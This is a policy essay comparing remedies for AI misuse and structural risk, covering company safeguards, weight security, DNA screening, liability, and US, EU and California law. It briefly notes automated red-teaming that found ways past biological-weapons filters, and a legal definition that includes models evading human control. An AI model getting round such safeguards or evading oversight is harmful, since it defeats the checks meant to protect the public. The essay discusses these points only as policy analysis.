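Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain of events in which an attacker acquires the means to do harm and uses them, the harm reaches its victims, and others respond. A policy can interrupt the chain at any of these points.

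AI companies mostly act at the beginning. They can check who their customers are and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for vetted users. They can also train models to refuse harmful requests, filter the answers and watch for suspicious use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version of this strategy. Ideally, companies would remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but nobody has found a reliable way to do this, and trying may also damage useful abilities.

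Safeguards need testing by people who try hard to defeat them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company used an automated system to meet its goal of finding ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders to whom it offers rewards for doing so. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and a hostile state might try harder than either Anthropic or the outsiders.

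Filters and customer checks don't stop someone who has stolen a model's weights (its trained parameters), so Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access the weights without a coworker's approval.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders and refuse to sell the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. This stops an attacker at a later stage, whichever AI model they used and even if they used none. Repairing software flaws in hospitals and power stations has the same advantage. Both measures depend on wide coverage, since an attacker needs only one careless supplier or one unrepaired system.

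### Remedies for structural risk

Safeguards at one company do little to reduce the pressure on its rivals to cut corners. For this reason, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the Delphi study, concludes that voluntary action is not enough and suggests regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency requirements. In the earlier example of a race, if a regulator had required both companies to run the same tests, neither could have gained an advantage by skipping them. This works only if the regulator can detect cheating and has authority over every serious competitor.

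Liability makes a disaster more expensive for the company that causes it, but in that example the extra losses had to be nearly three times the value of the prize to keep both companies careful. Compulsory insurance could help, since insurers would have reason to charge careless developers more. But no insurer could pay for a million deaths, so insurance would probably influence behaviour most where the potential disasters are smaller.

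Dependence on AI needs different remedies. Competition authorities could prevent any single supplier from becoming indispensable to banks or hospitals. Labour policy could help people keep their income and bargaining power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a fund proposed by Senator Mark Warner that would pay for retraining and give grants to employers that keep their staff. Such a fund could help workers move from jobs that AI does well to jobs that it does badly, but it would help them much less if AI could do almost every job.

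National rules also don't bind foreign competitors, so slowing a race between countries requires agreements between them. The United States and China have taken a first step by setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

Some measures work against both misuse and structural risk. A law requiring every developer to test whether its AI models can help people make biological weapons would make such help harder for terrorists to get. It would also reduce the advantage developers gain by rushing to release their models. A government could justify the law without knowing which risk was larger.

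### Where the remedies conflict

Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other, so the ranking matters more for them. In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would weaken competition. More institutions would then depend on the same models and share their flaws, just as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access to models that some safety research requires.

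Open-weight models spread power more widely, but they also give attackers access. Releasing too much is harder to correct than releasing too little, because a developer can release a closed model later but can't take back weights it has already published.

Watching for attackers can also make repression easier. Anderljung and Hazell report that the Chinese government has used face recognition and predictive policing to persecute the Uyghurs. Screening DNA orders poses little of this danger because it involves a small number of unusual purchases. Searching everyone's chatbot conversations for signs of a plot would give a government a tool it could easily use against its critics.

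An agreement between AI companies to slow down might be illegal. Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, since such deals usually harm customers. An agreement to delay new models could look much the same, even if the companies sincerely wanted more time for safety research. A law that set the pace for all companies would largely avoid this problem, because each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. But it could still protect the leading companies, for instance if it capped new models at a size that only they had reached.

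Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that faithfully carries out its user's wishes is safer for a doctor to use, but it is also more dangerous if the user is a murderer. They believe some approaches could in principle avoid this conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, but they also consider good governance essential.

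### What company policies cover

The leading developers' safety policies concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues list four sources of harm (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk) but place structural risk outside the scope of Google DeepMind's plan. They say that structural risks often need solutions specific to each risk, and that a developer can do little about problems that require new norms or institutions. One of them, Allan Dafoe, wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk with Zwetsloot, so they were familiar with the idea.

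This division of labour is reasonable for problems such as unemployment, which no AI company could solve alone. It is less convincing for competition, because Google DeepMind helps set the pace, though Shah and colleagues call for shared safety standards to prevent a race to the bottom. They also expect their technical work to help regulators, who can hold a model to a loosely worded standard only if engineers know how to train it to comply.

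OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company decided in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. By then it was already rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power, which a rival could avoid by not monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection from training to release, including safeguards against misuse and misalignment once a model is in public use.

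Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment and the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Automated research is the closest of these to structural risk, because AI that builds better AI could make a race much faster.

### What the law covers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It specifies four systemic risks:

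- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Weapons and cyberattacks are mainly misuse risks, and loss of control is mainly a misalignment risk. Manipulation could come from either, or from a company that wants more customers. Companies that sign the code must also look for other risks, including risks to society as a whole, so the code does not exclude structural harm. But it is much easier for a company to test a model for knowledge of viruses than for its effect on voters' influence over the state.

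California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A gradual loss of human influence over thirty years would not meet this definition because it is not a single incident.

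*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI at the beginning of December 2026. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). But it is voluntary, so a company under pressure from a rival can abandon it.

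The most developed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would also have blocked new state rules on the same subjects, but in November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Her version adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

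Other proposals address the race more directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from its risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. The speed limits and control over pace would address competition between companies, which safety tests alone do not.

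Amodei also believes that a leading company can improve its rivals by example, because rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to stay in front also encourages others to race. Both effects could be real, so Anthropic's influence on safety policies elsewhere doesn't show that its presence makes the race safer overall.

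Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but these bills will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so none of them should count as protection yet.

A law can reduce structural risks that it doesn't name. SB 53 can ease competitive pressure slightly without mentioning it, because every large developer it covers must meet the same requirements. It does less about dependence on AI, since neither audits nor safety tests preserve people's wages, skills or political influence.

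TechTarget suggests that this gap exists because cyberattacks and weapons fit into existing security law and somebody is clearly responsible for dealing with them, whereas the concentration of power or the loss of jobs results from many decisions over several years. Clear responsibility is a good reason to begin with misuse if it means that a law will remove more risk, but not if it only makes the law easier to write.

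### Does a focus on bad actors suit developers?

Critics could argue that emphasizing misuse serves developers' interests. If the main danger is a terrorist, a company can present itself as a defender and its product as a tool that somebody else abused. This draws attention away from the company's decision to release the model, its power over customers and its part in the AI race. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the related observation that the category of misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm.

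The way companies define misuse gives this charge some support. Shah and colleagues define it as something a user does against the developer's intent, and in their overview of it "the user is an adversary". Under that definition, a developer that deliberately used its own AI to seize power would not be committing misuse. The experts in the Delphi study, by contrast, placed most responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. According to MIT, one of them compared AI companies to social media platforms, which may be the best place to intervene even when individual users spread the falsehoods.

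However, rules against misuse usually put the burden on developers, who have to test models, filter answers, protect weights and sometimes give up sales. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions on releases partly because they fall on companies that build tools and not on the people who use them to do harm. Two bills in Congress would also let people sue AI developers and operators over hacking by AI agents, which a company that wanted to escape blame would have little reason to welcome.

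The structural explanation can be just as convenient for developers. A developer can say that competition left it no choice, much as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause. Whether a company's emphasis on misuse is self-serving therefore has to be judged by its actions. The charge is weak if the company accepts liability and outside checks on its own conduct, and much stronger if it supports penalties for malicious users but opposes every duty on developers.

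Anthropic's record is mixed on this test. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi credits the company with sometimes doing the right thing when it required real sacrifice, but criticises a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. The bill would have replaced so much state law that he was not sure it was better than no bill. Amodei has since publicly opposed broad limits on state law.

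### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on restricting AI and more on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue that a model often lacks the information to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email, for example, might be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the theft whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

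In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan defend this approach against the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson believes that AI develops abilities even its makers do not foresee, and that this may justify government power to keep dangerous products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are widely known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, license new ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these controls ineffective, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

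They also point to software that finds security flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can use them for free, yet defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. It later relaxed those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

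These precedents are less reassuring about the worst cases. Computer worms cost billions of dollars, but people survived them and improved their defences, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone had learned from it. Defenders are also struggling to keep up in cybersecurity, where thousands of flaws found by Anthropic's models remain unrepaired. Delaying the spread of a dangerous model by a few months can therefore be valuable. If hospitals needed a year to secure their systems, a four-month delay would give them a third of that time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release could give defenders this head start. They disagree with supporters of restriction mainly about stronger measures, such as bans on open-weight models.

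Resilience also depends on governments doing routine work well, such as funding repairs, sharing warnings, and helping schools, small businesses and local authorities that have few security experts. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record at this, and that restrictions tempt politicians because the president can impose some alone. If governments neglect this work for another ten years, a flawed restriction may be better than a sound resilience plan that nobody carries out.

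Narayanan and Kapoor's approach has an advantage for anyone who cannot decide which danger is larger. It includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, so it would address some structural risks as well as attacks. Most of it would be useful even if they are wrong about how powerful AI will become.

Their support for open models is the exception. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects so far do not prove that AI will keep resembling earlier inventions. If AI stops resembling them, widely available models could make a superintelligent system harder to control, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.
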